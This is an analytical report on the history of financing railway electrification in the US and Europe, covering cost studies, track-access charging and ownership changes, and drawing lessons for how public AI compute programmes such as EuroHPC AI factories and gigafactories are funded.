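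Congress had set aside $200 million in loan guarantees, about three quarters of the roughly $270 million the project would cost in 1980 prices. The guarantees would protect lenders if Conrail defaulted, but Conrail would still owe the money, and it was losing money at the time. "Uncertainty is anathema to lenders," its new chairman, Stanley Crane, wrote to Congress in 1981. Conrail decided it would need more public money than the guarantees offered, and it dropped the plan when the Reagan administration left electrification to the private sector.

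Dick and colleagues contradict themselves on whether Conrail's traffic forecast was too high or too low, so it is hard to judge whether the caution was justified.

In April 1981 Conrail also stopped running electric freight trains on lines that were already electrified. The electrified area was too small to justify separate maintenance shops, and the locomotives were old. Managers were also frustrated with Amtrak, which owned the line between Washington and New York. The two had argued about electricity bills, and Conrail had fitted meters to its locomotives to settle the disputes. Renting publicly owned wires was therefore not enough to keep freight companies running electric trains, at least where the wires covered only part of a journey. Tenants of a shared computing facility may also care about billing and scheduling as well as price.

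### The 1983 national study

The largest study, which the Brown Political Review cites, came from the US Department of Transportation in 1983. It modelled electrifying 29,000 route-miles belonging to 16 railroads, all on lines that each carried at least 30 million gross tons in 1978. Crews would wire about 1,000 route-miles a year, and 2,150 electric locomotives would replace 4,873 diesels. Infrastructure would cost $15 billion in 1980 prices. The electric locomotives would cost another $3.6 billion, but the railroads would save as much by not buying new diesels. Each year they would save about $800 million on energy and $1 billion on locomotive maintenance.

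The estimated return on electrification was 19.4% over 56 years, and 25.5% on the busiest 10,000 route-miles. These estimates include only the railroads' own savings, so benefits to others cannot explain why the railroads passed up these returns.

Fuel prices are a better explanation. The researchers assumed that electricity prices would rise by 2% a year and diesel prices by 3% until 2000, which makes diesel only about 19% more expensive relative to electricity after 18 years. When they held relative prices constant, the return fell from 19.4% to 14%, below the 15% that a company might require for a risky project. Diesel prices had already begun to fall by the time the researchers finished.

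The railroads also objected to any plan that would put large debts on their balance sheets. The study set out four ways of financing the wires:

| Model | Who finances the wires | Who owns them | What the railroads pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loan guarantee | Each railroad borrows, with a federal guarantee | Each railroad | Loan repayments |
| Federal ownership | The federal government | The Federal Railroad Administration | Rent under a lease |
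| Joint venture | Mainly the federal side, through finance or guarantees | The joint venture | A nominal investment at the start |
| Railroad-owned corporation | The corporation borrows, with a full federal guarantee | The corporation, which the railroads own jointly | A rental charge per kilowatt-hour |

The researchers thought the joint venture and the railroad-owned corporation most worth pursuing. Under the corporation model, the railroads would operate and maintain the wires, and their rent would repay the debt over 20 years, after which they might take over the wires. Outside finance did not change the project's rate of return, but it reduced the railroads' peak outlay. With outsiders financing three quarters of the overhead wires, that outlay was about $2 billion, against $3.3 billion without outside finance.

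A charge per kilowatt-hour also determines who loses money if the forecasts are wrong. If the corporation borrowed the $7.6 billion cost of the overhead wires at 10% interest over 20 years, it would need about $890 million a year. That is roughly 3 cents for each of the 30 billion kilowatt-hours that the study expected trains to use annually by 2010. If trains used half as much, the charge would raise half the money, and the federal guarantor could have to cover the rest. Under a fixed annual rent, the railroads would bear that loss.

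Shared AI compute involves the same choice. If users pay by the processor-hour, the funder loses money when machines sit idle, but if users commit to buying a fixed number of hours for several years, they take on that risk. A funder who wants small laboratories to take part will probably have to carry most of the risk, because those laboratories are no better able than Conrail was to promise payments years ahead.

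### Why nothing was built

The federal study ended by suggesting that individual railroads examine their own best routes in more detail. Dick and colleagues found no public record that any did.

Railroads had other uses for their money. Regulatory changes made mergers easier, and mergers paid back sooner and with less risk than electrification. Electrification talks at Southern and the Louisville and Nashville, as well as Conrail's plan, lost momentum as companies turned to mergers or short-term profit. Weak finances mattered too. Harrison reported that US railroads earned an average of 1.49% on their investment in 1976, and concluded that they could not pay for a national programme themselves. But weak finances were not the only obstacle, since Union Pacific also chose other investments after a 1980 study put the return on its main electrification proposal at 31.8%.

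Electrification also replaces a variable cost, fuel, with a fixed one, as a Canadian study pointed out in 1977. If traffic falls, a diesel railroad buys less fuel, but an electric one still has to pay for its wires. The Canadian researchers wanted to wire 400 miles first and operate them for five years to check the cost and benefit estimates before committing to a national programme.

Electrifying only part of a network weakens the investment case. Trains must change locomotives where the wires end, and field experiments for a 2016 California study found that this was likely to take between 60 and 222 minutes. The study estimated that delays at the edge of an electrified Los Angeles region could push more than 11 million tonnes of freight a year onto trucks. Waiting for a whole route to be ready also lowers the return. In a simulation of the main line from Los Angeles to Chicago, the return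 was 7% if electric trains could not run until the whole line was wired, and 12.9% if they could use each section as soon as it was ready.

Public bodies have faced similar obstacles. BC Rail, owned by the province of British Columbia, rejected electrification in 1968 and 1975. In 1982 it approved electrification for an 81-mile coal branch with two long tunnels. Diesel trains would have needed an $18.1 million ventilation system, while wiring the branch cost $20.9 million and electric locomotives cost only $1 million more than diesels. The railway therefore spent an extra $3.8 million to save about $2 million a year on energy, enough to recover the difference in about two years. It took the electric trains out of service in 2000, after coal traffic had dropped from six trains a day to less than one.

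In 1992, a public task force recommended electrifying 806 route-miles around Los Angeles to reduce smog, at a cost of $3.2 billion. Some planning documents had the railroads paying only 10% of the capital cost directly. The task force found that electrification would cut nitrogen oxides more cheaply than other measures that already had funding, but no one provided dedicated funding and the plan was abandoned. Caltrain, the commuter line south of San Francisco, also had a strong public case for electrification but needed more than that to get the money. It first studied electrification in 1992 and ran its first electric passenger trains in 2024.

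### Private and public returns today

The older studies focused mainly on saving money on oil. Current ones also count cleaner air and lower carbon emissions, which changes the answer to the spillover question.

Dick and colleagues modelled two lines over 20 years. One is a lightly used 169 km route that carries iron ore from Hibbing, Minnesota, to the port of Superior, Wisconsin. The other is a 1,023 km main line from Kansas City to Clovis, New Mexico, which carries 60 trains a day. The public return adds health and climate benefits and leaves out the railroad's taxes, which only move money from one party to another.

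| Line and method | Return to the railroad alone | Return to the public as a whole |
|---|---|---|
| Ore line, wires throughout | −5.7% | 5.4% |
| Ore line, battery trains that recharge under short stretches of wire | 3.5% | 22.5% |
| Main line, wires throughout | 7.2% | 23.5% |
| Main line, battery trains with wires over 30% of the route | 8.3% | 36.9% |

At a 7% required return, electrifying the whole main line would leave the railroad $48 million better off in present value, while the public would gain $4.7 billion. The railroad would receive about 1% of the net benefit. Some of the difference is tax, but most of it is the value of lower emissions. In the model, paying the railroad for those emission benefits raises its net gain by about $3.9 billion. Leasing space beside the track to a power company for transmission lines would help less, raising the railroad's return from 7.2% to 9.3%.

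The size of the public return depends on the prices the model gives to pollution. It follows federal guidance in valuing a tonne of carbon dioxide at $233, and a much lower value would make the gap much smaller. The health benefits also shrink over time, because the model assumes that railroads will replace old diesel locomotives with cleaner ones anyway. Full wires are not the best choice on every line. On the ore line, at a 7% required return, they lose money even from the public's point of view, and battery trains do far better.

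Spillovers are thus a weak explanation for why railroads did not electrify in the early 1980s, but a fairly strong one for why they do not today. The 1983 figures cover 56 years and the modern ones 20, so they are not strictly comparable. But it seems clear that the expected fuel savings that once made electrification look privately profitable have shrunk, and that most of the remaining benefit would go to other people.

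A grant tied to those benefits would therefore suit the main line better today than a loan guarantee. A funder of AI safety work should likewise first find out whether users have no reason to pay or are unwilling to take the risk of investing.

### The $1.1 trillion estimate

The railroad industry's cost estimate is far larger than any in the federal studies. The Association of American Railroads' *Why Doesn't America Have Overhead Freight Rail Catenaries?* puts the cost of electrifying "the 139,000 miles of track in the U.S." at $1.1 trillion, equal to 47 years of combined net income for the six Class I railroads. It does not explain how the $1.1 trillion was calculated.

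The association's total works out at about $7.9 million a mile. The 1983 estimate comes to about $61 billion in 2024 prices for 29,000 miles, or $2.1 million a mile. The 1983 figure counts route-miles, however, while the association refers to miles of track. A double-track line has two track-miles for every route-mile, so the 1983 cost per track-mile would be lower still and the gap wider. The association may mean route-miles, since 139,000 is close to the length it gives elsewhere for the whole freight network. Even then, its cost per mile is almost four times the 1983 federal estimate.

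The modern model's figure falls in between. Wires, substations and signals for the Kansas City line would cost $2.05 billion, or $3.2 million per route-mile of double track. Adding 224 electric locomotives at about $4.7 million each raises the total to roughly $4.9 million per route-mile. Caltrain's 2016 budget for electrification infrastructure was much higher, at $1.3 billion for 50 route-miles, or about $26 million per route-mile. That was a busy commuter line with stations and terminal tracks, and management and contingency costs nearly doubled the cost of the physical work. Still, US construction costs can evidently run far above a model's estimate, which makes the association's number more plausible than it first appears.

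Its main weakness is that it estimates the cost of wiring the whole network, which hardly anyone proposes. The 1983 study covered 29,000 miles, chosen because traffic there was heavy enough to justify wires. A quiet branch line would cost almost as much per mile to wire and save very little fuel, so the cost of wiring the whole network is a poor guide to whether to wire its busiest fifth.

The Association of American Railroads also objects that falling trees and storms could bring down the wires and stop traffic, that permits could take years, and that high-voltage lines would endanger workers. A national system would need 40–50 terawatt-hours of electricity a year, which the association says the current grid cannot supply. That is only about 1% of what the country uses, and construction would spread the extra demand over decades. Other countries have dealt with the permit and safety problems.

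The association also argues that foreign electrified railways mostly serve passengers and that their governments helped to build them. The first claim is only partly true, since electric trains haul heavy freight in Sweden, Australia, South Africa and India. The second is correct, but it supports the case for public finance, whose advocates make much the same point.

### The argument about short horizons

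Critics of the railroads, including the Brown Political Review, blame the pursuit of short-term profit. Others add that an executive may hold a post for about six years and receive pay that depends on near-term results, so a project that takes ten years to pay back mainly benefits a successor. On this view, railroads require returns of 15% or more, well above their borrowing costs, because they want their money back quickly.

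The arithmetic shows how much a required return can matter. The present value of a project is the sum, over all its years, of

(benefit − cost) / (1 + r)^t

where r is the required return and t is the number of years from now. At 3%, a saving of $100 in 15 years' time is worth $64 today. At 18% it is worth about $8. Wiring the Kansas City line gains the railroad $1.3 billion at 3% and loses it $1.2 billion at 18%, though nothing about the trains or the wires has changed. The length of the forecast has a similar effect. On the ore line, full wires lose money over 10 years even when the public benefits count, and make money over 50 years even for the railroad alone.

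Some of the history fits this account. Southern Pacific worried about eight years of lower earnings per share, and Conrail's managers spent the 1980s trying to turn losses into quick, low-risk profits. But a company close to insolvency has good reason to care about the next few years, and the government owned most of Conrail.

Some long-term owners have not electrified either. BNSF, which owns the Kansas City line, has belonged since 2010 to Berkshire Hathaway, an investment company known for keeping businesses for decades. The industry's heavy capital spending also suggests that its managers are not impatient. Competition may also reduce the railroads' own gain from electrifying. If every railroad cut its costs this way, some of the savings would go to customers through lower freight rates, though less would go to the many customers served by only one railroad.

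Southern's offer to the Tennessee Valley Authority helps separate impatience from caution. A railroad that cared only about the next few years would have had little interest in new electric locomotives, which take years to pay for themselves. Southern was willing to buy them, partly because they would replace diesels it would otherwise have bought. It would not buy the wires, which would be worth little more than scrap if its forecasts of fuel prices or traffic were wrong. Caution seems to explain more of the record than short horizons do, although the two reinforce each other, because a manager who will leave in six years has even less reason to make a risky investment that takes sixteen to pay off.

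## How European states and users pay for rail, and what changes of ownership did

In 1982 the Southern Railway offered to buy electric locomotives if the public paid for the wires. Most European countries now divide the cost in much the same way, but European states put up most of their wires when a single state railway owned the track and ran all the trains. They introduced charges for using the track later.

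### Wires first, access charges later

Sweden's state railway began running electric trains on its northern iron-ore line in 1915 and on the main line from Stockholm to Gothenburg in 1926. The French state railway finished electrifying the line from Paris to Lyon in 1952, and British Rail completed the East Coast route to Edinburgh in 1991. Each railway bought the wires and the locomotives and kept the savings on fuel. None had to agree with a separate train company on how to share the risk, the issue over which the American talks tended to fail.

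European law began to separate track from trains with Directive 91/440, which took effect on 1 January 1993 and required railways to keep separate accounts for each. According to the European Commission's *Ninth monitoring report on the development of the rail market* (2025), freight companies gained the right to run trains across the EU from 2007, international passenger companies from 2010, and domestic passenger companies from December 2020. Sweden had already split its track from its train company in 1988.

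The old integrated railways almost certainly electrified most of the network before the split. IRG-Rail counted about 3,000 km of newly electrified route between 2019 and 2023. At that pace, railways would have electrified about 23,000 km since 1993, less than a fifth of the roughly 132,000 km that now have electric power. This is a rough estimate, since they may have built faster in the 1990s.

Nobody was collecting track access charges when the original wires were installed, so those charges did not finance them. Passengers and freight customers paid part of the cost through fares and freight rates. Governments paid the rest, sometimes long afterwards. When Germany reorganised its railways in 1994, the federal government took over about €34 billion of their debts. The French state took over €35 billion of its infrastructure manager's debt in 2020 and 2022. Those debts covered far more than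 electrification, but they show that fares and charges had not paid for the networks in full.

The European record is good evidence that a state owning both track and trains can electrify a network, but weaker evidence that a separate infrastructure manager can pay for electrification out of track charges. Separate managers have continued to electrify lines, but in Germany, for example, public grants pay for most new construction.

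### How the charging rules work

The EU directive's section on *Infrastructure and services charges* gives governments, infrastructure managers and regulators different jobs. The main steps are these:

1. The government sets the charging framework. The infrastructure manager works out the charges, publishes them and collects them. It must charge rival operators the same for equivalent services.
2. The manager starts from the direct cost of running the train. In return the operator may use the track, the signals and any overhead wires, but it buys its electricity separately.
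3. The manager may add a charge for scarce capacity on a congested line, adjust charges for noise and other environmental harm, and bill operators who reserve train paths and don't use them.
4. The state may allow mark-ups to recover more of the fixed cost, but only "if the market can bear this". The manager divides traffic into at least three segments (freight, passenger services under public contract, and other passenger services) and judges what each can pay.
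5. The government signs a contract with the manager for at least five years and agrees the payments for the whole period in advance.
6. An independent regulator checks the charges and the list of segments.

Mark-ups of this kind resemble Ramsey's rule, which puts the largest mark-up on the users least likely to leave. But the directive bars any mark-up that would drive out a segment able to pay its direct cost plus a return the market can bear. Managers must also identify services that nobody runs yet but somebody might, and they cannot charge a mark-up for those.

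Under a separate rule for new investment, the manager may charge more to recover the long-term cost of a particular project if the project improves efficiency and could not otherwise go ahead. Users could pay for new wires under this rule.

Charges rise steeply when users have to cover more of the fixed cost. LISEA, a private company that manages a French high-speed line, charged €48 per train-kilometre in 2023, about three times the French average, even though public bodies had paid a large part of the construction cost. A few small German freight lines that receive no subsidy charged between €30 and €50.

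The five-year contract partly solves the hold-up problem, because the government commits itself before the manager spends. The manager must also keep a register of its assets, so that both sides can estimate what repairs and replacements will cost. Train operators may comment on the contract before anyone signs it. But the directive allows for countries that vote their budgets each year, so their parliaments can still cut the payments. A government's promise to fund shared compute for several years would have the same weakness if the money had to come from each annual budget.

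### One freight train's charge

Freight train operators in Germany faced an average charge of €3.17 per train-kilometre in 2024, according to the Bundesnetzagentur's *Railway Market Analysis 2025* (2025), an annual survey by the German rail regulator. A federal subsidy reduced the average to €2.18. At these rates, the charge for a 500 km journey was about €1,585, of which the operator paid about €1,090 and taxpayers paid the other €495.

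The subsidy is the smaller part of the public contribution. German infrastructure managers spent about €17.1 billion in 2024, or nearly €15 per train-kilometre. At that rate, a 500 km run corresponds to about €7,400 of spending, of which the freight operator paid roughly 15%. The average includes new lines and upgrades that freight may never use, and much of the spending would remain if the train did not run, so it is not the cost of that particular train.

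Passenger operators paid more, averaging €7.96 per train-kilometre for long-distance trains and €5.71 for regional ones, so the same 500 km would have cost them €3,980 and €2,855. Some of the difference probably reflects track wear, and some reflects what each kind of customer can afford.

European monitoring data do not separate the direct cost from the mark-up, but a decision in Norway allows a rough estimate for one country. When the Norwegian transport ministry halved the mark-up rates, passenger charges fell by around 20%, according to IRG-Rail's *14th Annual Market Monitoring Working Document* (2026). If nothing else changed, mark-ups had made up about two fifths of the charge.

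Freight operators usually pay little more than direct cost. In the mid-2010s the CGEDD, an inspectorate of the French environment ministry, reported the infrastructure manager's estimate that freight charges and state compensation together covered marginal cost, but only about a quarter of full cost.

### What users cover in four countries

SNCF Réseau, which manages the French network, collected €6.6 billion in charges in 2024, about 58% of the €11.4 billion that French infrastructure managers spent that year. The Assemblée nationale's *Note sur le financement du système ferroviaire* (2025) puts the charges at 84% of SNCF Réseau's turnover, but turnover excludes investment grants from the state, regional authorities and others, so this figure overstates how much of the network's cost the charges cover.

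In Germany in 2024, user charges came to €6.1 billion, about 36% of spending. Grants and other outside funding for investment came to about €7.9 billion, or 46%, and four fifths of that was federal money. Outside funders paid three quarters of the cost of new and expanded lines. Spending was unusually high because investment in the existing network had risen by nearly 40% in a year, so users may pay a larger share when spending is lower.

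Sweden keeps its charge below €1 per train-kilometre. Infrastructure managers in the countries that IRG-Rail monitors spent roughly €15 per train-kilometre in 2023. If Swedish costs are close to that average, charges cover less than a tenth of them.

In Estonia, which joined the EU in 2004, infrastructure managers set charges, but public funds cover more than 95% of them directly.

| Country | Electrified share of network | Charges as a share of network spending | Public money behind the charges |
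|---|---|---|---|
| France | About 60% | About 58% | The state helps to pay a fixed part of the charge for regional trains |
| Germany | About 55% | About 36% | Two thirds of the charges come from regional trains, most of which run under subsidised public contracts |
| Sweden | About 75% | Probably under 10% | The state compensates freight operators for part of their costs |
| Estonia | Under 20% | Under 5% after direct state payments | Public funds pay more than 95% |

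The Swedish network is the most electrified of the four, but its users pay the lowest charges of the three larger countries. IRG-Rail explains that Sweden electrified all its busy lines and has historically had cheap electricity for trains.

The percentages also depend on whom a government subsidises. It can pay the infrastructure manager, which lowers the charge to train operators, or it can let the charge stay high and help the operators pay it. Taxpayers bear the cost either way, but in the second case the accounts show it as user revenue. The European Commission (2025) puts infrastructure spending and payments for contracted passenger services at a combined €178 per EU inhabitant in 2022.

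The choice of charge still affects how operators use the network. France's average charge of €15.92 per train-kilometre is about three times the European figure, and its trains carry twice as many passengers as the European average. IRG-Rail attributes this to large trains, which operators favour because they pay for each train rather than each passenger. A charge per booking on a shared computer would likewise encourage users to run a few very large jobs.

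Managers can also lose revenue from users. The directive lets them charge more for goods crossing the EU's outer border on track of a different gauge, and transit freight to and from Russia was once an important source of income for the Baltic railways. That traffic shrank after 2022. Between 2019 and 2024, the passenger share of track charges rose by 40 percentage points in Latvia and 47 in Estonia. Others had to pay for the maintenance that the tracks still needed.

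### Disputes over charges in 2025 and 2026

German charges rose in 2025 by about 16% for freight and 18% for long-distance passenger trains. DB InfraGO, the state-owned company that manages most of the network, then applied for a further average rise of about 16% for 2026. If both increases applied in full, the 500 km freight journey would cost about €2,130 before any subsidy, a third more than in 2024.

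Rising costs partly explain why some users paid more even though the state put in more money. DB InfraGO's spending on materials rose by 20% in 2024 and its staff costs by 14%. From 2024 the federal government also replaced some of its grants to the railway with new equity, which raised track charges because they include a return on equity but not on grants. A legal cap on increases for regional trains shifted more of the cost to other trains.

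In a separate German dispute over access, the regulator told DB InfraGO to leave competitors a quarter or more of the long-distance train paths on some of its fullest routes. DB InfraGO is challenging the ruling in court, according to *EU & National Updates*, a bulletin from ALLRAIL, a lobby group for new passenger operators. DB InfraGO belongs to the same group as Germany's dominant long-distance operator, whose rivals had only 7% of that market in 2024. ALLRAIL has an obvious interest in the dispute, but the case shows why European law doesn't leave such decisions entirely to an infrastructure manager whose sister company runs trains on its network.

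In France the argument is about how much commercial passenger operators can afford to pay. The IGEDD, the successor to the CGEDD, found that charges took an average of 40% of those operators' revenue in 2019, a high share by European standards. It also found that the mark-ups had changed repeatedly and unpredictably, which makes it hard for a new company to decide whether to buy trains that will last for decades. In February 2026 the French regulator, ART (2026), approved SNCF Réseau's charges for 2027 to 2029 with one reservation, so operators know the rates for those years but not whether later ones will be affordable.

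### Railtrack, Network Rail and Great British Railways

Britain went further than any other large European country in privatising its railways. In 1994 the government moved British Rail's track, signals and stations into a company called Railtrack, and in 1996 it sold Railtrack on the stock market. Private companies ran the trains and paid Railtrack for access, while contractors maintained the track. Much of the public money reached Railtrack indirectly, through government subsidies that the train companies used to pay for access.

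On 17 October 2000 a cracked rail broke under an express train near Hatfield, north of London, and four people died. Railtrack had known about the cracks but had not yet replaced the rail. It lacked reliable records of the condition of its track, so it could not tell how many other rails might break. It imposed more than a thousand emergency speed limits, which disrupted trains across the country for months.

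Repairs and compensation to train companies pushed Railtrack to a loss of £534 million before tax in the year to March 2001. The estimated cost of its largest project, upgrading the West Coast Main Line, had also risen to several times the original figure. In October 2001 the government refused to provide more money, and a court put the company into administration, a form of insolvency in which it kept operating. Network Rail, a company without shareholders, took over a year later.

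*U.S. and European Freight Railways* (Furtado, 2013) cites research concluding that access charges could not finance a privately owned network. But when Britain sold the track, it also separated it from the trains and handed maintenance to contractors, so private ownership was not the only possible cause of the network's problems. Network Rail kept the separation but later brought maintenance back in-house, which suggests that its managers thought outsourcing was partly to blame.

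Removing the shareholders did not bring costs under control either. Network Rail borrowed with a government guarantee, and in 2014 official statisticians reclassified the company and its debt of more than £30 billion as part of the public sector. Britain's National Audit Office reported in 2016 that the estimated cost of the company's largest electrification project, the Great Western main line, had risen from £1.6 billion to £2.8 billion since 2014. Ministers postponed and then cancelled several sections, and the route now uses electric trains that also carry diesel engines. Still, a private owner might not have been willing to electrify the line.

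The present government is reversing much of the 1990s reform. A law passed in 2024 brings passenger services into public ownership as private operators' contracts end. In November 2025 ministers introduced a Railways Bill to merge Network Rail and those services into one public body, Great British Railways, which would allocate train paths and run most passenger trains. Freight companies and independent passenger operators worry that it will favour its own services. EU separation rules are meant to prevent this conflict of interest.

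The government is also still looking for private money. Railway Pro (2026) reported that in June 2026, when Network Rail was still in charge of the track, the British rail regulator decided to cut the fees Network Rail charges outsiders to cover the risks of their projects on the network. These outsiders include private investors, ports, property developers and freight companies. Outsiders can still pay for projects on a publicly owned and operated railway, though they seem more likely to pay for a station or siding they will use than for hundreds of kilometres of wire.

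Estonia sold a majority stake in its railway in 2001 without separating track from trains. It renationalised the railway in 2007 because, on the account Furtado cites, regulation had made private management unworkable. A railway that must open its track to rivals at a regulated price has less reason to invest in that track. In both countries the government ended up owning the infrastructure again, because the trains had to keep running. A state that sells a facility other people depend on may still bear the financial risk.

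Private ownership has survived on a smaller scale. Most privately owned infrastructure managers in IRG-Rail's survey run local networks, and nearly all the main national managers remain publicly owned.

### Why Europe's railways carry less freight

Anyone proposing the European model has to explain why US railroads, which have almost no electrified lines and no general duty to share their tracks, carry a much larger share of freight. In 2009, rail carried 36.8% of US freight and 9.9% of EU freight, measured in tonne-kilometres (one tonne moved one kilometre). Furtado tried to work out how much of this gap came from conditions that railway policy could not change.

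If European railways had carried the same share of freight as US railways, they would have moved about 1.26 trillion tonne-kilometres in 2009 instead of 0.36 trillion. Furtado adjusted the US figures step by step to estimate how much of this 0.90 trillion difference would disappear if the US had Europe's level of competition from ships, its shorter journeys and its smaller coal traffic. Vassallo and Fagan had done a similar calculation for 2000.

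| Reason for the gap | Share in 2000 | Share in 2009 |
|---|---|---|
| More competition from ships and other non-land transport in Europe | 25% | 26% |
| Shorter overland journeys in Europe | 45% | 46% |
| Less coal in Europe | 13% | 26% |
| Unexplained, and possibly due to policy | 17% | 2% |

Geography and the type of goods thus explain between 83% and 98% of the gap. The difference between the two estimates suggests that the exact figures deserve little weight. Coal made up a larger share of US traffic in 2009 than in 2000 but has fallen a great deal since, so a new calculation would probably give a different answer. Policy also accounts for some of the effect attributed to geography. A 1920 US law requires ships carrying goods between US ports to be built in the US and owned and crewed by Americans, which makes coastal shipping more expensive and helps the railroads.

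Passenger priority seems to explain little of the gap in market share. Vassallo and Fagan listed it among several probable causes of the 17% they could not otherwise account for, so on their figures it explains less than that. Passenger priority probably matters more for costs. In 2024, the average kilometre of European route carried about 45 passenger trains and nine freight trains a day. Fourteen countries reported giving first priority to passenger trains under public contracts when lines are full, while only four put freight first. Freight trains have to fit into the remaining slots, which they often lose during engineering works.

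The average European freight train carried 516 tons in 2010, against 3,585 on the large US railroads, so Europe needed about seven times as many trains to move the same tonnage. Europe's lighter goods explain some of this gap, but its trains of heavy bulk goods were also far smaller than American ones. Furtado attributes most of the difference to infrastructure and equipment. A typical European freight train is about 500 metres long and an American one about 2,000. Operating costs per ton-mile were almost four times as high in Europe, while revenue per ton-mile was only about twice as high.

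Longer sidings and stronger track would have helped freight, but European governments spent mainly on passenger services, especially high-speed lines. Freight companies had a right to use the network but little say in what governments invested in next. Evaluators who rent time on a state computer designed for university research could be in a similar position.

Opening the tracks to competitors has changed which companies carry rail freight more than it has changed how much freight goes by rail. New entrants raised their share of the EU market from 39% in 2018 to 49% in 2022. *Challengers achieve record market share but a gloomy picture for rail freight*, from the freight operators' association ERFA, reports that challengers held 58% across the regulators' countries by 2024, but that traffic and reliability were both falling. The Slovenian regulator AKOS reports that freight train-kilometres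 in those countries fell by another 3% in 2025. Much of the recent decline follows weak industrial output, so it is little evidence of how the access rules affect traffic. Germany did better over a longer period, with rail freight growing by 41% between 2005 and 2024 and road freight by 18%.

The US recovery came instead from a 1980 law that let railroads set their own prices and drop unprofitable routes, after which they ran longer trains and cut costs. Furtado argues that reform worked there because it gave railroads more control over their networks, while European reform divided control between different bodies. However, research on whether dividing control raises or lowers efficiency is mixed, and conditions vary so much between countries that the effect is hard to isolate. Even in the US, a 2007 study for the railroad industry estimated that governments would have to provide about 30%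 of the capital needed to expand the network's capacity by 2035.

### Incompatible national power systems

Each European state chose the power supply for its own railway, and the resulting systems are incompatible. An electric train from Amsterdam to Warsaw must run on 1,500 volts direct current in the Netherlands, 15,000 volts alternating current in Germany, and 3,000 volts direct current in Poland. France uses 1,500 volts on some lines and 25,000 on others. Spain has three voltages and three track gauges.

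The differences persist because each country made a reasonable choice when it began electrifying. German, Austrian and Swedish railways settled on one system early in the twentieth century. Engineers later developed a cheaper one that draws power at the same frequency as the public grid, and most countries that electrified afterwards adopted it. The countries that started early had already bought substations and locomotives, and would have had to replace both to switch.

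Railways can change locomotives at the border or buy more expensive ones that work on several systems. Signalling also differs between countries, so neither option solves the whole problem. The common European signalling system covered only 9% of the monitored network in 2024, and countries have installed different versions of it. In its *Sixth integrated progress report* (2026), IRP, a platform of European governments that works on international passenger trains, still asks member states to support "go-everywhere" trains.

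US freight railroads largely avoid this problem because diesel locomotives carry their own power supply. Europe has it because many governments invested public money without a common standard, and the states that invested earliest now have some of the systems that are most expensive to change.

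## How existing public AI compute programmes are financed and run

European countries electrified their railways separately and still have incompatible systems, but they are buying AI compute together. They do this through the European High Performance Computing Joint Undertaking (EuroHPC JU), which pools money from the EU and participating countries for supercomputers. Public bodies own the mid-sized computers it supports, called AI factories. Private companies are to own and run much larger ones, called AI gigafactories.

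### The EU's AI factories

An AI factory is a public supercomputer with support staff who help researchers and companies use it for AI. EuroHPC JU was overseeing 19 AI factories in July 2026, along with 13 "antennas" that connect users elsewhere (EuroHPC JU, *The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call*, 2026).

The EU can pay up to half of both the purchase price and the running costs of an AI factory's computer, and the host country and its partners pay the rest. JUPITER, at the Jülich research centre in western Germany, cost about €500 million to build and run for six years. EuroHPC JU paid half, and the German federal government and the state of North Rhine-Westphalia each paid a quarter. EuroHPC JU owns the machine, Jülich operates it, and the funders divide the access time according to what they paid. EuroHPC JU's *EuroHPC supercomputers confirm Europe's strong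 position in global rankings* (2026) ranks JUPITER fifth in the world in November 2026. It has the computing power of about 24,000 Nvidia H100s, a 2022 processor that officials use as a unit of measurement.

Of the programmes discussed here, EuroHPC JU's is closest to European rail. The state pays, a public body owns the equipment, and companies use it. The main difference is that small firms pay nothing, while train operators pay at least the direct cost of running a train. Since small firms aren't charged, EuroHPC JU rations hours through applications. When it opened AI factories to industry in 2025, it promised small firms an answer within two working days on requests for up to 5,000 processor-hours, and within four on requests for up to 50,000. Larger projects get a fuller review, which takes about ten working days.

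A grant of 50,000 hours would run 100 processors for three weeks. That is enough to adapt an existing model or run a large set of tests on one, but far too little to train a frontier model. EuroHPC JU reserves no fixed share of AI factory time for safety testing, though testers can apply for time like anyone else.

### How Article 12b divides the cost of a gigafactory

A gigafactory is supposed to be big enough to train very large models and then run them for many users. Article 12b of the Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation (EU) 2026/150* (2026) sets out who pays for one:

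1. A consortium, usually led by companies, builds and runs the site in an EU member state.
2. The Union pays up to 17% of the capital expenditure on the computing equipment. Alternatively, it commits in advance to buying access time of the same value.
3. One or more participating states at least match the Union's contribution.
4. The consortium pays the rest of the investment and all the operating expenditure.
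5. The Union and the states get access time in direct proportion to the money they put in.

The table applies these rules to a site with €4 billion of computing equipment, assuming that the Union pays its maximum towards the equipment and the states match it exactly.

| Funder | Pays for equipment | Share of equipment cost | Share of hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | €680 million | 17% | 17% |
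| Participating states | €680 million | 17% | 17% |
| Private consortium | €2.64 billion, plus all operating costs | 66% | 66% |

The public side would thus get about 34% of the hours. That is a good bargain for the public side, which would pay 34% of the equipment cost and nothing for electricity, staff or buildings. EuroHPC JU would also own its part of the computer for at least five years. If it then transferred that part to the consortium, the Union would receive further access time worth the equipment's remaining value.

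The Union gets less for its money if it buys hours instead, because the operator's price also has to cover running costs. Suppose electricity, staff and buildings cost another €2 billion over five years, and the operator sells every hour at cost. Supplying all the hours then costs €6 billion, and the same €1.36 billion of public money buys about 23% of them.

The EU's compute hours are free for public bodies, for industrial research funded by certain EU programmes, and for the private innovation work of small and fast-growing firms. EuroHPC JU's governing board must reserve some hours for EU-funded research, which gets priority in scheduling. It may also give free time to competitively selected projects that build open frontier models. If one type of user gets far more or far less time than its demand justifies, the board must correct the imbalance.

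The consortium decides what to charge for its 66% of the hours. Article 12b sets no price rule for those hours and gives no regulator the power to review the charges, whereas European rail law provides both a price rule and a regulator with that power.

### The reverse of the rail arrangement

At an AI gigafactory, companies provide the infrastructure and the state buys computing access for its users, which reverses the arrangement on European main lines, where the state provides the fixed infrastructure and companies pay to run trains on it.

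| | European main railway | AI gigafactory |
|---|---|---|
| Who raises the capital | Mostly the state | Mostly private companies |
| Who owns the infrastructure | Usually the state | The consortium, or partly EuroHPC JU if it pays for equipment |
| Who operates it | An infrastructure manager, usually public | The consortium |
| Who pays for access | Train operators | The Union and participating states, and private customers |
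| Who bears the loss if demand is low | Mostly the taxpayer | Mostly the consortium |

The nearest railway parallel is Amtrak, which receives public support and runs trains on freight companies' track. US law gives Amtrak's trains preference over freight, but this right is less effective because the freight companies control the schedule. In 2024 the Justice Department sued the freight railroad Norfolk Southern for delaying trains on one of Amtrak's routes.

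Public users of a gigafactory would face a similar risk. If a government needs a large block of processors at once, for example to train a model, EuroHPC JU's *Tender Specifications* (2026) require the consortium to provide it only "on a best-efforts basis". The operator schedules other public work alongside that of its commercial customers.

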